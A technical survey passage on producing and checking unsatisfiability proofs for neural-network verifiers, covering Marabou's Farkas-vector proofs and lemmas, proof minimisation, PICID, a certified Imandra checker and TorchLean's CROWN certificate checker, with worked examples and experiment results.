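The limits are [-1, 1] for the inputs, [-2, 2] for s1 and s2, [0, 2] for z1 and z2, [0, 4] for a1 and a2, and [2.5, 4] for y.

Isac and colleagues use a variant of the Farkas test for this form. Take a vector w with one entry per equation, and add up the equations with those weights. The result is a single sum Σ c_j·V_j, which every solution must make equal to 0. Within the limits, the largest value the sum can take is

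Σ c_j·u_j over the positive c_j, plus Σ c_j·l_j over the negative c_j.

If this is below 0, there is no solution. Conversely, if the equations and limits have no solution, some w proves it. The entries of w may have either sign because the rows are equations.

Consider the leaf where both neurons are on, so a1 and a2 are 0. With w = (1, 1, 1, -1, -1), everything cancels except

2·x1 - y + a1 + a2 = 0.

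The left-hand side is at most 2 - 2.5 + 0 + 0 = -0.5, so this leaf contains no counterexample.

An inaccurate w does little harm. Marabou's form already includes the repair by Neumaier and Shcherbina, because every variable has bounds that can be used to bound the leftover terms, so the checker only has to compute the sum reliably.

### Keeping the vectors during the search

Marabou solves its linear programs with the simplex algorithm, which repeatedly rewrites the equations. Each rewritten equation is a weighted sum of the original ones, so when a rewritten equation contradicts a limit, the weights in that sum are the vector w.

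The solver also tightens limits as it runs, often using limits it has already tightened. There can be thousands of these steps, and many have no effect on the final contradiction, so storing a proof of each would waste memory. Isac and colleagues instead keep two vectors for each variable, one for its current lower limit and one for its current upper limit. Each vector records how to derive the limit directly from the ground limits, which are those set by the query, a case split or a lemma.

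All vectors start at zero. Suppose an equation V_i = Σ c_j·V_j gives a new upper limit for V_i. The new vector is the sum of

- c_j times the upper-limit vector of V_j, for each positive c_j,
- c_j times the lower-limit vector of V_j, for each negative c_j, and
- the weights of the equation itself.

For a lower limit, the two kinds of vector trade places.

In the case where the first neuron is on, z1 = y - z2 gives z1 ≥ 2.5 - 2 = 0.5, with the vector (0, 0, -1, 0, 0). Then s1 = z1 - a1 gives s1 ≥ 0.5. Adding the weights of this equation gives the vector (0, 0, -1, 1, 0), which stands for the sum

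y - z2 - a1 - s1 = 0.

This proves s1 ≥ 2.5 - 2 - 0 = 0.5 from ground limits alone. The tightened limit on z1 no longer appears, so Marabou can discard its derivation.

When a variable's lower limit exceeds its upper limit, subtracting the lower-limit vector from the upper-limit vector gives w. Vectors from higher in the tree stay valid after a case split, because a split can only tighten the ground limits. An old vector may then prove a tighter limit than the one it was stored for.

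For an ACAS Xu network, this encoding has about 910 variables and 605 equations before preprocessing, not counting constants. The vectors hold 1.1 million numbers, or about 9 megabytes at 64 bits each. This size doesn't depend on how many limits the solver tightens.

### Lemmas for the ReLU

Some tightening steps use the ReLU itself and don't follow from any weighted sum of equations. Marabou stores these as bound-tightening lemmas. The 2022 version allows five rules:

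| Known limit | New limit |
|---|---|
| z ≥ l, with l positive | s ≥ l |
| s ≥ l, with l positive | z ≥ l |
| z ≤ u | s ≤ u |
| s ≤ u, with u zero or negative | z ≤ 0 |
| s ≤ u, with u positive | z ≤ u |

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) also uses the rule that s ≥ 0 implies a ≤ 0. A lemma consists of the known limit, a vector that proves it, the rule and the new limit. The new limit counts as a ground limit at that node and everywhere below it.

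In the running example, lemmas make the case split unnecessary. At the root, the third equation gives z1 ≥ 0.5, so s1 ≥ 0.5 and a1 ≤ 0. The same argument gives a2 ≤ 0. The vector (1, 1, 1, -1, -1) now gives -0.5 at the root, as it did in the leaf. The proof is a single node, while the α,β-CROWN tree for this property had three leaves.

### How the checker walks the tree

The checker visits the tree depth first and keeps a list of the current limits:

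1. At the root, it compares the equations, limits and ReLU constraints with the query.
2. On entering a node, it applies the limits from the case split.
3. It checks the node's lemmas by recomputing each known limit from its vector and confirming that an allowed rule gives the new one.
4. If the node has children, it confirms that they are the two cases of a ReLU in the query.
5. If the node is a leaf, it computes the largest value of the weighted sum and confirms that it is negative.
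6. On leaving a node, it restores the earlier limits.

None of this requires division, which Isac and colleagues consider an advantage for numerical stability. If a split sets a variable's upper limit below its lower limit, the leaf's witness is just that variable, and no vector is needed.

### The ACAS Xu experiment

Isac and colleagues tested four properties on each of 45 ACAS Xu networks, giving 180 queries. Marabou answered "unsat" on 113 of them, meaning that the property holds. The proofs for these 113 queries had over 1.46 million leaves in total, and the check failed on 77 of those leaves.

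For 97 of the 113 queries, every leaf passed. Most of the other 16 had only a few failed leaves, but one had many. Isac and colleagues suspect that this query has its own numerical problem, such as equations with very small coefficients.

The checker passes each failed leaf to cvc5, a general-purpose SMT solver that is slower but uses more reliable arithmetic. cvc5 showed that all 77 were unsatisfiable, taking less than 20 seconds for each. Marabou's "unsat" answers were therefore all correct, including those with faulty proofs.

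SMT solvers do badly on whole networks, but a leaf is much easier because the splits have already fixed the phases of some neurons. Isac and colleagues suggest letting the verifier do most of the search and leaving the numerically difficult pieces to a more precise solver, such as cvc5. That solver then becomes part of the trusted computing base, unless it also produces a proof that can replace the failed leaf.

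Recording the proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average. Checking was faster than solving "by a factor of 66.5% on average", which probably means that checking took about a third as long.

The 5.7% is only part of the overhead of producing proofs, because the team ran the experiments with some of Marabou's bound-tightening methods switched off, as these did not yet support proofs. By default, Marabou 2.0 runs a CROWN-style analysis at every new node of the search, but the proof format has no rule for the slanted lines that such an analysis uses. Wu and colleagues report that proof mode also didn't support parallel solving. These gaps may partly explain why Marabou with its own checker solved only 1 of the 200 convolutional problems in Duong and colleagues' comparison.

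### What the check left out

Cordeiro and colleagues point out that Marabou's checker is a C++ component of Marabou itself and uses floating-point arithmetic. It can therefore make rounding errors. Suppose the property is y < 2, so Marabou searches for an input with y ≥ 2. In the leaf where both neurons are on, the sum 2·x1 - y + a1 + a2 can be exactly 0, and (1, 0) is a real counterexample. In a larger network, a rounding error could turn such a 0 into a tiny negative number, and the checker would accept a false proof. The count of 77 failures also comes from this checker. Komendantskaya gives its floating-point precision as one reason for building the later, exact checker in Imandra.

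The other gap is preprocessing. Before the search, Marabou tightens variable bounds, removes ReLU constraints whose phase is already fixed, merges equal variables and eliminates constants. It starts recording the proof only afterwards, so the proof covers the simplified query, not the original.

A false limit from preprocessing would therefore go unnoticed and, like the false intermediate bounds in the CROWN example, could make the checker accept a false property. Preventing this would require Marabou to record the preprocessing steps too, or the checker to start from the original network and derive the limits itself.

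### Why trees can grow exponentially

Each split can double the number of leaves, so a proof for a network with n unstable neurons may need up to 2ⁿ leaves. Lemmas and well-chosen splits usually avoid most of this growth.

Suppose a network adds up the outputs of 20 copies of the running example, each with its own two inputs. The maximum sum is 40, and the property to prove is that the sum is at most 40.5. Marabou's linear constraints allow a copy's output to reach 4 until the tree has fixed one of that copy's neurons as off or both as on. After that, they allow at most 2.

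With 18 copies decided and two undecided, the constraints still allow a sum of 44 and leave too much slack for any lemma to apply. So every path in the tree must decide at least 19 copies. (Turning off both neurons of a copy lowers its maximum to 0, but this takes two splits, so it doesn't shorten the path.) The tree therefore has at least 2¹⁹ leaves, more than half a million.

A person would prove that each copy's output is at most 2.025 and add up the 20 bounds. Each of these proofs needs only one node with lemmas, like the earlier proof for 2.5. But Marabou's format can't combine them, because a lemma must follow from a vector and a ReLU rule, not from a separate proof by contradiction.

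A better format would fix this example, but probably not every example. Isac and colleagues note that finding polynomial-size proofs for all properties that hold would settle a major open problem by showing that NP = coNP, which may be false. Restricting the networks doesn't help much. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output.

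### Removing lemmas that the proof does not use

On ACAS Xu, the 2022 proofs averaged about 13,000 leaves, so the trees were manageable. The lemmas take up more space because Marabou records them before it is clear which ones the proof will need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) ran the same 180 queries with 16 gigabytes of memory, and 57 of them ran out of memory. On the queries that every version solved, proofs contained about 302,000 vectors on average. At 605 numbers per vector, that is roughly 1.5 gigabytes if Marabou stores every entry.

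Their method works backwards from each leaf:

1. Compute the weighted sum Σ c_j·V_j for the leaf's vector.
2. List the limits it uses: the upper limit of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower limit of each variable with a negative one.
3. Keep the lemmas that supplied any of these limits.
4. Repeat the analysis on the vectors that prove those lemmas, considering only lemmas that Marabou learned earlier.

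Once Marabou has finished with a subtree, it can delete every lemma there that no proof has used.

A leaf may also depend on a lemma it doesn't need. In the paper's example, the weighted sum is at most -2 when a lemma lowers a pre-activation's upper bound from 1 to 0. Without the lemma, the sum is at most -1, which is still a contradiction.

The minimisation step therefore calculates how much each lemma contributes to the sum, and drops lemmas from the smallest contribution up, as long as the sum stays negative. This order removes as many lemmas as possible for that vector, but it may not be best for the whole tree, so another variant starts with the lemmas that depend on the most other lemmas. Both variants ignore lemmas that the proof must keep anyway.

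The published pseudocode also drops a lemma when this would bring the sum to exactly 0. That is fine when the vector proves another lemma, but at a leaf it removes the contradiction. A correct checker would reject the leaf, so this error could invalidate a valid proof but could not make a false one pass. Dropping lemmas also reduces the margin that protects the leaf from rounding errors, which is another argument for an exact checker.

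The averages for the variant that starts with the most dependencies were as follows:

| Benchmark | Vectors per proof, before → after | Checking time in seconds, before → after | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 53,145 | 66.37 → 8.15 | +8.4% |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 163,592 → 51,493 | 13.77 → 2.77 | +20.2% |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,633 → 365 | +10.0% |
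| MaxLeaky (wine classifier) | 55,343 → 34,847 | 2.67 → 1.89 | -1.4% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,027 | 0.32 → 0.11 | +7.3% |
| safeNLP | 55,067 → 10,063 | 5.89 → 0.97 | +8.1% |

The proofs shrank by 37% to 82%, and checking time fell by 29% to 88%. On CORA, checking the original proofs took 1,633 seconds, longer than the 1,278 seconds Marabou had needed to find them.

Most of the reduction came from the dependency analysis alone. On ACAS Xu, the analysis also raised the number of proved properties from 82 to 107, and no query ran out of memory. With the variant in the table added, the proofs were smaller, but Marabou proved only 96 properties and ran out of memory on 20 queries. Even on the small safeNLP networks, 224 of the 1,080 queries still exceeded a 2-gigabyte limit, down from 272.

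### Using proofs to guide the search

PICID uses the same analysis to speed up verification. It combines Marabou with CaDiCaL, a SAT solver that handles the on/off decisions. A closed leaf's proof shows which of those decisions the contradiction depends on.

In the worked leaf, the sum 2·x1 - y + a1 + a2 relies on a1 ≤ 0 and a2 ≤ 0, so it needs both neurons to be on. PICID can record that no counterexample has both on, which is equivalent to the cut δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1. In a larger network where the path to the leaf contained 50 other splits, the record would omit those splits and so rule out every later case in which both neurons are on.

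PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, so checking them no longer requires Marabou's own checker. The existing checker Carcara can check them in arbitrary-precision arithmetic. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it has far less code than PICID and many people use it. PICID can also split a query among several workers and combine their proofs, which Marabou 2.0 couldn't do.

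More than 99% of PICID's proofs passed the check. PICID gave a wrong answer on one query, and the proof identified steps that could have caused the error. In the 2022 experiment, by contrast, the answer was correct every time a check failed. The proofs still do not cover preprocessing.

### Proving a smaller network instead

Some verifiers save time by verifying a smaller, abstract network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a witness for this approach that combines a proof that the property holds for the abstract network with a proof that, if it holds there, it also holds for the original.

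The abstraction method is from CORA, a verification toolbox. It removes neurons with similar limits and adds an interval to the next layer to cover their possible contributions. In the running example, removing the second neuron gives y = z1 + p, where p can be anything in [0, 2]. Marabou can treat p as an extra input. The abstract output is at most 4, which is enough to prove that y is at most 4.5.

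For "y is at most 3.5", the abstract network has a counterexample at x1 = x2 = 1 with p = 2, but it is false because the original network outputs 2 at that input. The verifier must then restore some of the removed neurons and try again, which here means going back to the original network. Elboher and colleagues produce a proof only after verification succeeds, so the earlier attempts can use any verifier, including one that can't produce proofs.

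To confirm the abstraction, the checker needs the original network, the abstract network and valid limits on the removed neurons. It multiplies those limits by the neurons' outgoing weights and compares the result with the added interval. Because CORA computes the limits by interval bound propagation, the checker can recompute them.

An inconsistency in the paper's example shows why the abstraction needs to be checked. The three removed neurons contribute between -0.55 and -0.45 to the output, but the Marabou query uses the interval from -0.05 to 0.45, which the paper gave earlier as the bounds on the output itself. If the query contained only the two remaining hidden neurons, it would exclude the original network's behavior. Marabou could then produce a valid proof about the wrong network, and only the check of the abstraction would catch the error.

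Elboher and colleagues have not yet implemented or measured any of this. They expect smaller proofs because the abstract network has fewer neurons, but the size of its proof tree can still be exponential in the number of neurons that remain.

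## A proved-correct exact checker in Imandra

Marabou's C++ checker is subject to rounding errors and may have bugs, so a group that includes some of Marabou's developers rewrote it in Imandra. Imandra is both a programming language (a subset of OCaml) and a theorem prover, so it can run a program and prove theorems about the same source code. Its real numbers have arbitrary precision.

*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version of the checker and proves only some basic facts of linear algebra about it. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, ITP 2025) proves the full result, that if the checker accepts a proof tree, the query stored with that tree has no solution.

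### Polynomials instead of matrices

The Imandra checker tests each leaf's vector w with the same calculation as the C++ checker, expressed in a different form. It writes each equation as a linear polynomial that must equal 0, and each limit as one that must be at least 0, such as u - V for an upper limit or V - l for a lower one. A valid witness gives each equation a multiplier of either sign and each limit a non-negative multiplier, so that when the multiplied polynomials are added, all the variables cancel and a negative constant remains.

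The vector w contains only the multipliers for the equations, and the checker works out the others. If a variable has a positive coefficient c in the weighted sum, the checker multiplies its upper limit by c. If c is negative, it multiplies the lower limit by |c|. In the running example, the leaf where both neurons are on had the sum 2·x1 - y + a1 + a2, with y at least 2.5. Adding the limits gives

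2·x1 - y + a1 + a2 + 2·(1 - x1) + (y - 2.5) + (0 - a1) + (0 - a2) = -0.5.

The test requires each coefficient to be exactly 0. In floating point the test would often fail, but in exact arithmetic the variables always cancel, because the checker takes the multipliers on the limits from the sum. The test also rejects a constant of exactly 0, so it can't accept the false property "y < 2" from the earlier rounding example.

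The soundness proof for this test is the usual Farkas argument. The sum is negative everywhere, but it would have to be non-negative at a solution, so no solution exists. The proof takes nearly 200 lines in Imandra, including the auxiliary lemmas.

Others had already proved the Farkas lemma formally, but some of those proofs depend on large matrix libraries, and Desmartin and colleagues found polynomials easier for Imandra to automate. Using polynomials required an extra theorem, which states that if the polynomials have no common solution, neither do Marabou's matrix and limits. This is obvious on paper because each polynomial corresponds to one constraint, but proving it for the limits in Imandra took some work. The program builds each limit's polynomial from the variable's position but tests whether a point is within the limits by going through the list one entry at a time, so the proof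 had to connect the two.

### From the leaves to the tree

The rest of the proof is by induction on the tree. The checker allows two kinds of split. One divides a variable's range at a value k, which the node stores once, so rounding can't leave a gap between the two cases. The other is Marabou's usual split of a ReLU into its off and on cases.

Any solution of the parent query satisfies one of the two ReLU cases. If s is negative, then z = 0. Otherwise z = s, so the extra variable a = z - s is 0. So if neither child has a solution, the parent has none either. The matrix stays the same throughout the induction because Marabou's splits now change only limits.

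The paper's printed version of this lemma mistakenly sets the upper limit on s to 0 in both cases. For the first neuron of the running example, neither case would then contain the point (1, 0), where s1 = 1. The paper's code listing correctly changes the lower limit in the on case. The printed version is false, so Imandra could not have proved it, and a checker written from it could have accepted false proofs.

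The theorem covers trees with splits and leaf vectors, but not the bound-tightening lemmas that Marabou derives from the ReLU. Desmartin and colleagues implemented these lemmas in Imandra without proving them sound. The published checking function reads past any lemmas stored at a node, so a leaf that depends on one would fail. This is safe, but the proofs may need more leaves. With lemmas, the running example needed a single node to prove that y is at most 2.5. Without them, it needs three leaves:

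| Leaf | Vector w | Largest value of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| s1 ≤ 0 | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 + 2 - 2.5 = -0.5 |
| s1 ≥ 0 and s2 ≤ 0 | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 + 0 - 2.5 = -0.5 |
| s1 ≥ 0 and s2 ≥ 0 | (1, 1, 1, -1, -1) | 2 - 2.5 + 0 + 0 = -0.5 |

The theorem also does not establish which proofs the checker will accept. A program that rejected every file would satisfy it too, so only experiments can show that the checker is useful.

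### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires that the matrix, the limits and the solution vector have matching sizes, and that each ReLU split refer to a constraint in the query.

The 2023 code shows why the size condition matters. Its function for adding up a row goes through the coefficients and both lists of limits together, and if one list ends early, it returns the sum so far. For example, when checking the false property "y is at most 1.5" with the sum z1 + z2 - y, a file could list y first and leave out the limits on z1 and z2. The function would then return -1.5, and the checker would wrongly find a contradiction. The 2025 theorem covers a function that checks both the sizes and the tree, so running the tree check alone on a malformed file would not give the same guarantee.

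A more serious gap is that the query comes from Marabou, which writes the matrix, the limits and the ReLU constraints to the same JSON file as the tree. If a limit in the file is false, this checker can accept a false property, as the C++ checker can. The theorem would still be true, because it covers only points within the stated limits. The 2025 slides by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues list the gap between network and query as future work.

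How the checker runs adds to what a user must trust. The public code, *Imarabou* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024), can run inside Imandra as an ordinary program, or a user can extract it to OCaml, compile it and give it a JSON file. It can't currently check a specific proof in Imandra's logic mode, where the prover reasons about code. The developers consider this unimportant because they want theorems about the algorithm in general. When the checker accepts a proof, the user therefore has the output of a compiled program whose source code has a theorem, rather than an Imandra theorem about that query.

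| Trusted part | What an error could cause |
|---|---|
| Imandra's prover | A false theorem about the checker |
| The definitions in the theorem | A true theorem about something other than the intended query |
| Extraction, the OCaml compiler and Zarith, the arithmetic library | A running program that behaves differently from the proved code |
| The JSON parser | Different numbers in the checker than in the file |
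| The encoding of the network and property | A correct proof about the wrong network or property |

Imandra's prover is a complex program that automatically chooses induction schemes, rewrites formulas and applies earlier lemmas, which is why the human-written proofs are so short. Desmartin and colleagues say others could repeat the work in Isabelle, Lean or Rocq. A second proof in one of these would make the result depend less on Imandra's prover being correct.

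Exact arithmetic doesn't help if the file has the wrong numbers. For example, no binary floating-point number equals 0.1, so if an exporter shortened a stored weight to "0.1", the checker would be analyzing a slightly different network.

### Where the time went in 2023

The first version could store a vector as a list or as a map. A list is easier to reason about because Imandra already has proved facts about lists, but reaching an entry means going through all the earlier ones. A map stores entries in a search tree and finds each one in far fewer steps. It also returns a value for every position, so a proof doesn't have to deal with lists of different lengths.

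The group also let users choose whether to check the ReLU lemmas or assume them. Assuming them saves time but makes the result unreliable, since a false lemma would go unnoticed.

Desmartin and colleagues timed all four combinations on proofs for five ACAS Xu problems. The C++ checker checked every lemma. All times are in seconds:

| Network and property | C++ | Lists, lemmas assumed | Lists, lemmas checked | Maps, lemmas assumed | Maps, lemmas checked |
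|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(2,9), 3 | 5.1 | 167 | 878 | 15 | 4,785 |
| N(2,9), 4 | 5.7 | 207 | 1,020 | 11 | 8,818 |
| N(3,7), 3 | 10.6 | 300 | 1,494 | 25 | 1,639 |
| N(5,7), 3 | 2.6 | 58 | 311 | 50 | 12,276 |
| N(5,9), 3 | 15.1 | 425 | 2,210 | 31 | 6,265 |

With lists, a full check took 120 to 180 times as long as in C++, and the slowest took 37 minutes. The lemmas took about 80% of that time.

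With the lemmas assumed, switching from lists to maps made the checker 11 to 18 times faster on four of the five problems. Both versions compute with the same exact numbers, so exact arithmetic can't account for most of the list version's running time. On those four problems, the map version took only two to three times as long as the C++ checker, although it did less work because it skipped the lemma checks.

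When the checker checked the lemmas, maps were slower than lists on all five problems, by a factor of almost 40 on one. The report's closing remark mistakenly reverses this result. The group took the odd pattern as a sign of inefficient code, which seems likely.

### 456 proofs and no disagreement

For the 2025 experiment, Desmartin and colleagues used smaller networks and switched off Marabou's ReLU lemmas, so that the theorem covered everything the checker did. In one benchmark, coav, a network with 137 ReLU neurons predicts collisions between two vehicles on curved paths. The other benchmark is a robot controller with 32 ReLU neurons. Marabou produced 293 proofs for the first and 213 for the second, and the researchers kept those smaller than 5 megabytes.

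| | coav | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Accepted by both checkers | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou's mean solving time | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| C++ checker, mean | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker, mean | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Over the whole set, these averages come to about 42 minutes of solving, 6 seconds of checking in C++ and a little over 3 hours of checking in Imandra. Desmartin and colleagues report a slowdown by a factor of 4.56 to 4.76, which is Imandra's checking time divided by Marabou's solving time. Imandra was about 900 times slower than the C++ checker on the robot proofs and about 8,000 times slower on coav.

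Desmartin and colleagues suggest that Imandra's checking time may be proportional to Marabou's solving time regardless of network size, but two averages are weak evidence for this. On average, the C++ checker took ten times as long for a robot proof as for a coav proof, while Imandra took only 8% longer. Perhaps most of Imandra's time is fixed overhead, such as loading the file, or perhaps the robot proofs have more leaves but each is quicker to check. The paper attributes Imandra's slowness to exact arithmetic and lists, but it doesn't measure the effect of either separately or report parsing time.

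Lists are a plausible cause. The encoding has at least three variables per ReLU neuron, so at least 411 for the coav network. Each variable has two limits, and the checker writes each limit as a polynomial with one entry per variable and one for the constant. A single leaf's limits therefore take about 340,000 entries, more than 99% of which are zero. A sparse format would store fewer than 2,000.

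Exact checking with a proved checker is practical for networks with around a hundred neurons and proofs of a few megabytes, if half a minute per property is acceptable. The experiment doesn't show that it catches anything the C++ checker misses. In 2023 the group had planned to look for proofs on which the C++ checker fails for numerical reasons and the proved checker doesn't. They found none among the 456 proofs, perhaps because rounding errors are less likely to matter in small proofs with few leaves.

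The ACAS Xu proofs from 2022 would be a harder test. The C++ checker rejected 77 leaves in those proofs even though they were unsatisfiable. An exact checker could show whether Marabou wrote invalid vectors for those leaves or the C++ checker rejected valid ones because of rounding errors. The exact checker would first need proved rules for the lemmas those proofs use, and probably a faster way to store vectors.

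## TorchLean's CROWN certificate checker

The Imandra checker has to accept the bounds in Marabou's file without checking them. TorchLean, a library for Lean, avoids this by computing bounds from the network itself. Lean, like Imandra, is both a programming language and a theorem prover. Users can define, train and run a network in TorchLean, and a checker compares an external tool's bounds with those Lean derives from the same network definition. George and colleagues developed TorchLean with Huan Zhang, who works on α,β-CROWN and was first author of the original CROWN paper.

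### The network as a Lean definition

TorchLean represents a network as a graph. Each node has an operation (such as a weighted sum or a ReLU), a list of the nodes it reads from, and the shape of its output. A node may read only from earlier nodes, so evaluating them in order defines a function, and one can prove theorems about it in Lean. The running example has four nodes: the inputs, the pair s1 and s2, the pair z1 and z2, and the output y.

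The same graph can be evaluated with different kinds of numbers. Real numbers give the function that the theorems describe, floating-point numbers give a program that runs, and intervals give interval bound propagation.

Networks from outside TorchLean have to be imported. For competition benchmarks, a Python script reads the network and property files and writes the weights, input region and constraints to a JSON file. If the script mixed up two weights, Lean would check the wrong network. George and colleagues therefore treat the import as a trust boundary, a step that users must trust or check by other means.

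### What the external tool supplies

The witness is another JSON file. For each node it gives an interval, a lower and an upper linear function of the inputs, and for ReLUs a slope α and optionally a phase β. For the running example with α = 0, the contents would be:

| Value | Interval | Lower function | Upper function | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | [-2, 2] | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 | |
| s2 | [-2, 2] | x1 - x2 | x1 - x2 | |
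| z1 | [0, 2] | 0 | (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 | 0 |
| z2 | [0, 2] | 0 | (x1 - x2)/2 + 1 | 0 |
| y | [0, 4] | 0 | x1 + 2 | |

As in the forward format described earlier, the checker can derive each row from earlier rows, but the file grows with the number of inputs. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, each neuron's two functions take 1,570 numbers.

β has a different meaning here than in α,β-CROWN, where it is a multiplier on a split condition. In TorchLean it records a neuron's phase: -1 for off, 1 for on and 0 for undecided. The checker accepts -1 only if the interval's upper limit is at most 0, and 1 only if the lower limit is at least 0. It then uses the exact line for a neuron that is on or off, and the usual upper and lower lines for an undecided one.

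β therefore tells the checker nothing that it couldn't read off the interval. It also can't express a split on a neuron. In the case s1 ≤ 0 of the running example, α,β-CROWN would treat the first neuron as off, but the interval for s1 is still [-2, 2], so TorchLean's checker would reject β = -1. Narrowing the interval to [-2, 0] wouldn't help, because the checker computes [-2, 2] from the inputs.

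A split of the input region does fit the format, because each part has its own intervals. To prove that y is at most 2.5, a tool can divide the square at x1 = 0.5:

- For x1 in [-1, 0.5], s1 and s2 lie in [-2, 1.5], and the slanted lines give y ≤ (6·x1 + 12)/7 ≤ 15/7, or about 2.14.
- For x1 in [0.5, 1], y is at most 2.4, as in the clipping example.

George and colleagues describe certificates in which each part of the input region has its own table of bounds. The checker must also confirm that the parts cover the whole region.

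### Checking the file

The checker goes through the nodes in order and does the following:

1. It confirms that the node exists in the graph, that its shapes are right and that it has already processed the nodes it reads from.
2. It recomputes the node's bounds from those earlier nodes and compares the result with the supplied bounds.
3. Once it has processed every node, it tests whether the output bounds imply the property.

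For a classifier, the last step tests whether the correct class's lowest possible score exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. If any step fails, the checker rejects the file and the property stays unproved.

### Two rules for comparing bounds

George and colleagues give two different rules for the comparison in step 2. In their sample code for intervals, the supplied interval may be wider than the recomputed one but not narrower. In their description of the α/β-CROWN format, the checker rounds all the numbers to a fixed grid and then requires the bounds to match.

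The difference probably arises because comparing coefficients isn't enough to show which of two linear functions is looser, whereas comparing endpoints is enough for intervals. For example, 0.5·x1 + 2.6 is a valid, looser replacement for the upper function x1 + 2, although its coefficient on x1 is smaller. To confirm this, a checker would have to minimise the difference, 0.6 - 0.5·x1, over the input square and find that it is never below 0.1. This isn't hard, but testing for equality is simpler and also fits TorchLean's theorems, which assume that every entry in the file agrees with a fixed calculation from earlier entries.

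The grid is there because PyTorch and Lean may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. But rounding to a grid can go wrong in both directions. Suppose the grid has steps of 0.001 and the checker computes an upper limit of 0.5004:

| Supplied upper limit | Wider is allowed | Match on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5006 | accepted | rejected (0.501 and 0.500) |
| 0.4996 | rejected | accepted (both 0.500) |

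The matching rule rejects the first limit, which is valid, and accepts the second, which isn't justified. A finer grid makes these errors smaller but doesn't eliminate them. The matching rule also penalises a tool that takes the earlier precaution of widening its bounds slightly before export.

The checker can compute every interval and function itself from the network, the input region and the slopes. Since the certificate's values must match the checker's, the slopes are the only part of the certificate that can affect the proved bound. The other values are still useful for finding bugs. If the external tool used a different padding convention or an outdated weight file, its bounds would probably not match Lean's.

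The tool can't supply better intermediate bounds in this format. For the second-layer neuron t = y - 2.5, intervals give an upper limit of 1.5 and a backward pass gives 0.5. The checker would reject 0.5 in the interval column, although the upper function for t in the same file, x1 - 0.5, proves it. A future version could take the tighter of the two limits at each node with very little extra computation.

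### What Lean has proved

George and colleagues prove their strongest result for intervals. If the inputs lie in their stated intervals and each later interval follows from earlier ones by the interval rules, then every node's value lies in its interval. They also prove that TorchLean's own interval program satisfies these conditions, so its intervals are sound for any graph made of supported operations. Both proofs go through the graph node by node, like the earlier induction over layers.

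TorchLean also proves that the upper and lower lines for a single ReLU are valid on [l, u] if α is between 0 and 1 and β agrees with the interval.

The theorem for CROWN bounds is more conditional. As stated in TorchLean's *End-to-end CROWN certificate-checking framework (graph dialect)*, it assumes that

- every node reads only from earlier nodes,
- the values are those the network computes,
- every bound in the file agrees with the checker's step function, which computes a node's bound from earlier bounds, and
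- the step function is sound for each operation.

The conclusion is that each node's value lies between its two linear functions. The induction is short, and establishing the last assumption takes most of the effort. According to TorchLean's *CROWN/LiRPA soundness proofs (overview)*, a separate module contains the operation-by-operation proofs for α-CROWN and α/β-CROWN steps. Soundness remains an explicit assumption for functions such as tanh and exp, whose results vary between software libraries.

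The theorem covers only nodes that have both a value and a bound. If a file left out the output's bound, the theorem would still hold but would prove nothing about the output, so the checker's final step has to check that this bound is present.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Intervals contain the values at every node, in real arithmetic | Proved for supported operations |
| The two ReLU lines are valid | Proved, given α in [0, 1] and a consistent β |
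| CROWN functions bound the values at every node, in real arithmetic | Proved, given a sound rule for each operation |
| The numbers in a particular file are right | Replayed by a program |
| The imported graph is the intended network | Trusted or tested |

### Thirty MNIST properties

George and colleagues tested TorchLean on 30 properties of fully connected MNIST networks, written in VNN-COMP's format. The program returns "safe" if its bounds exclude every counterexample and "unknown" otherwise.

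| Program | Method | Properties proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Intervals | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | CROWN with a backward pass for the property | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| Lean | The same, with imported α | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| External tool on a CPU | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| External tool on an A100 GPU | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

Lean could not confirm at least seven of the external tool's 13 results, and it took longer than that tool while proving fewer properties. It proved none with interval bounds, which have the most complete soundness theorem. The six properties it did prove relied on a backward pass, which the general CROWN theorem doesn't directly cover because that theorem is about computing each node's bound from those of earlier nodes.

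Importing the optimised slopes reduced the time by 37% but didn't increase the number of properties proved. George and colleagues conclude that tighter results typically require witnesses that also contain better intermediate bounds, splits or both.

In the running example, with interval bounds on t, the choice of slope α does not change the upper bound on the second-layer neuron's output, because the calculation uses only upper lines. A tighter bound on t or a split lowers that upper bound.

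Better intermediate bounds seem the more likely explanation for the gap between 6 and 13. α-CROWN doesn't split, so the external tool must have proved its seven extra properties with better bounds alone. It can optimise its slopes for the hidden neurons as well as for the output, and slopes tuned to tight intermediate bounds may not help much in a checker that has looser ones. An experiment that exported the tight bounds together with the slopes that prove them would settle this, but George and colleagues don't report one. Splits would be needed to go beyond 13.

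### The digits test

In a smaller test, the checker certified 318 of 360 handwritten digits against changes of up to 0.02 in each pixel. Each check took 0.032 milliseconds on average and at most 0.057. The classifier chose the right digit for 349 of the 360 images.

The test is much easier than the MNIST benchmark because the classifier is linear. It multiplies 64 pixel values by a matrix to get ten scores and has no ReLUs to relax. Some of the 42 images without a certificate may also be robust, because the checker compares separate bounds on the scores instead of bounding their differences. Bounding the differences would be exact for a linear classifier.

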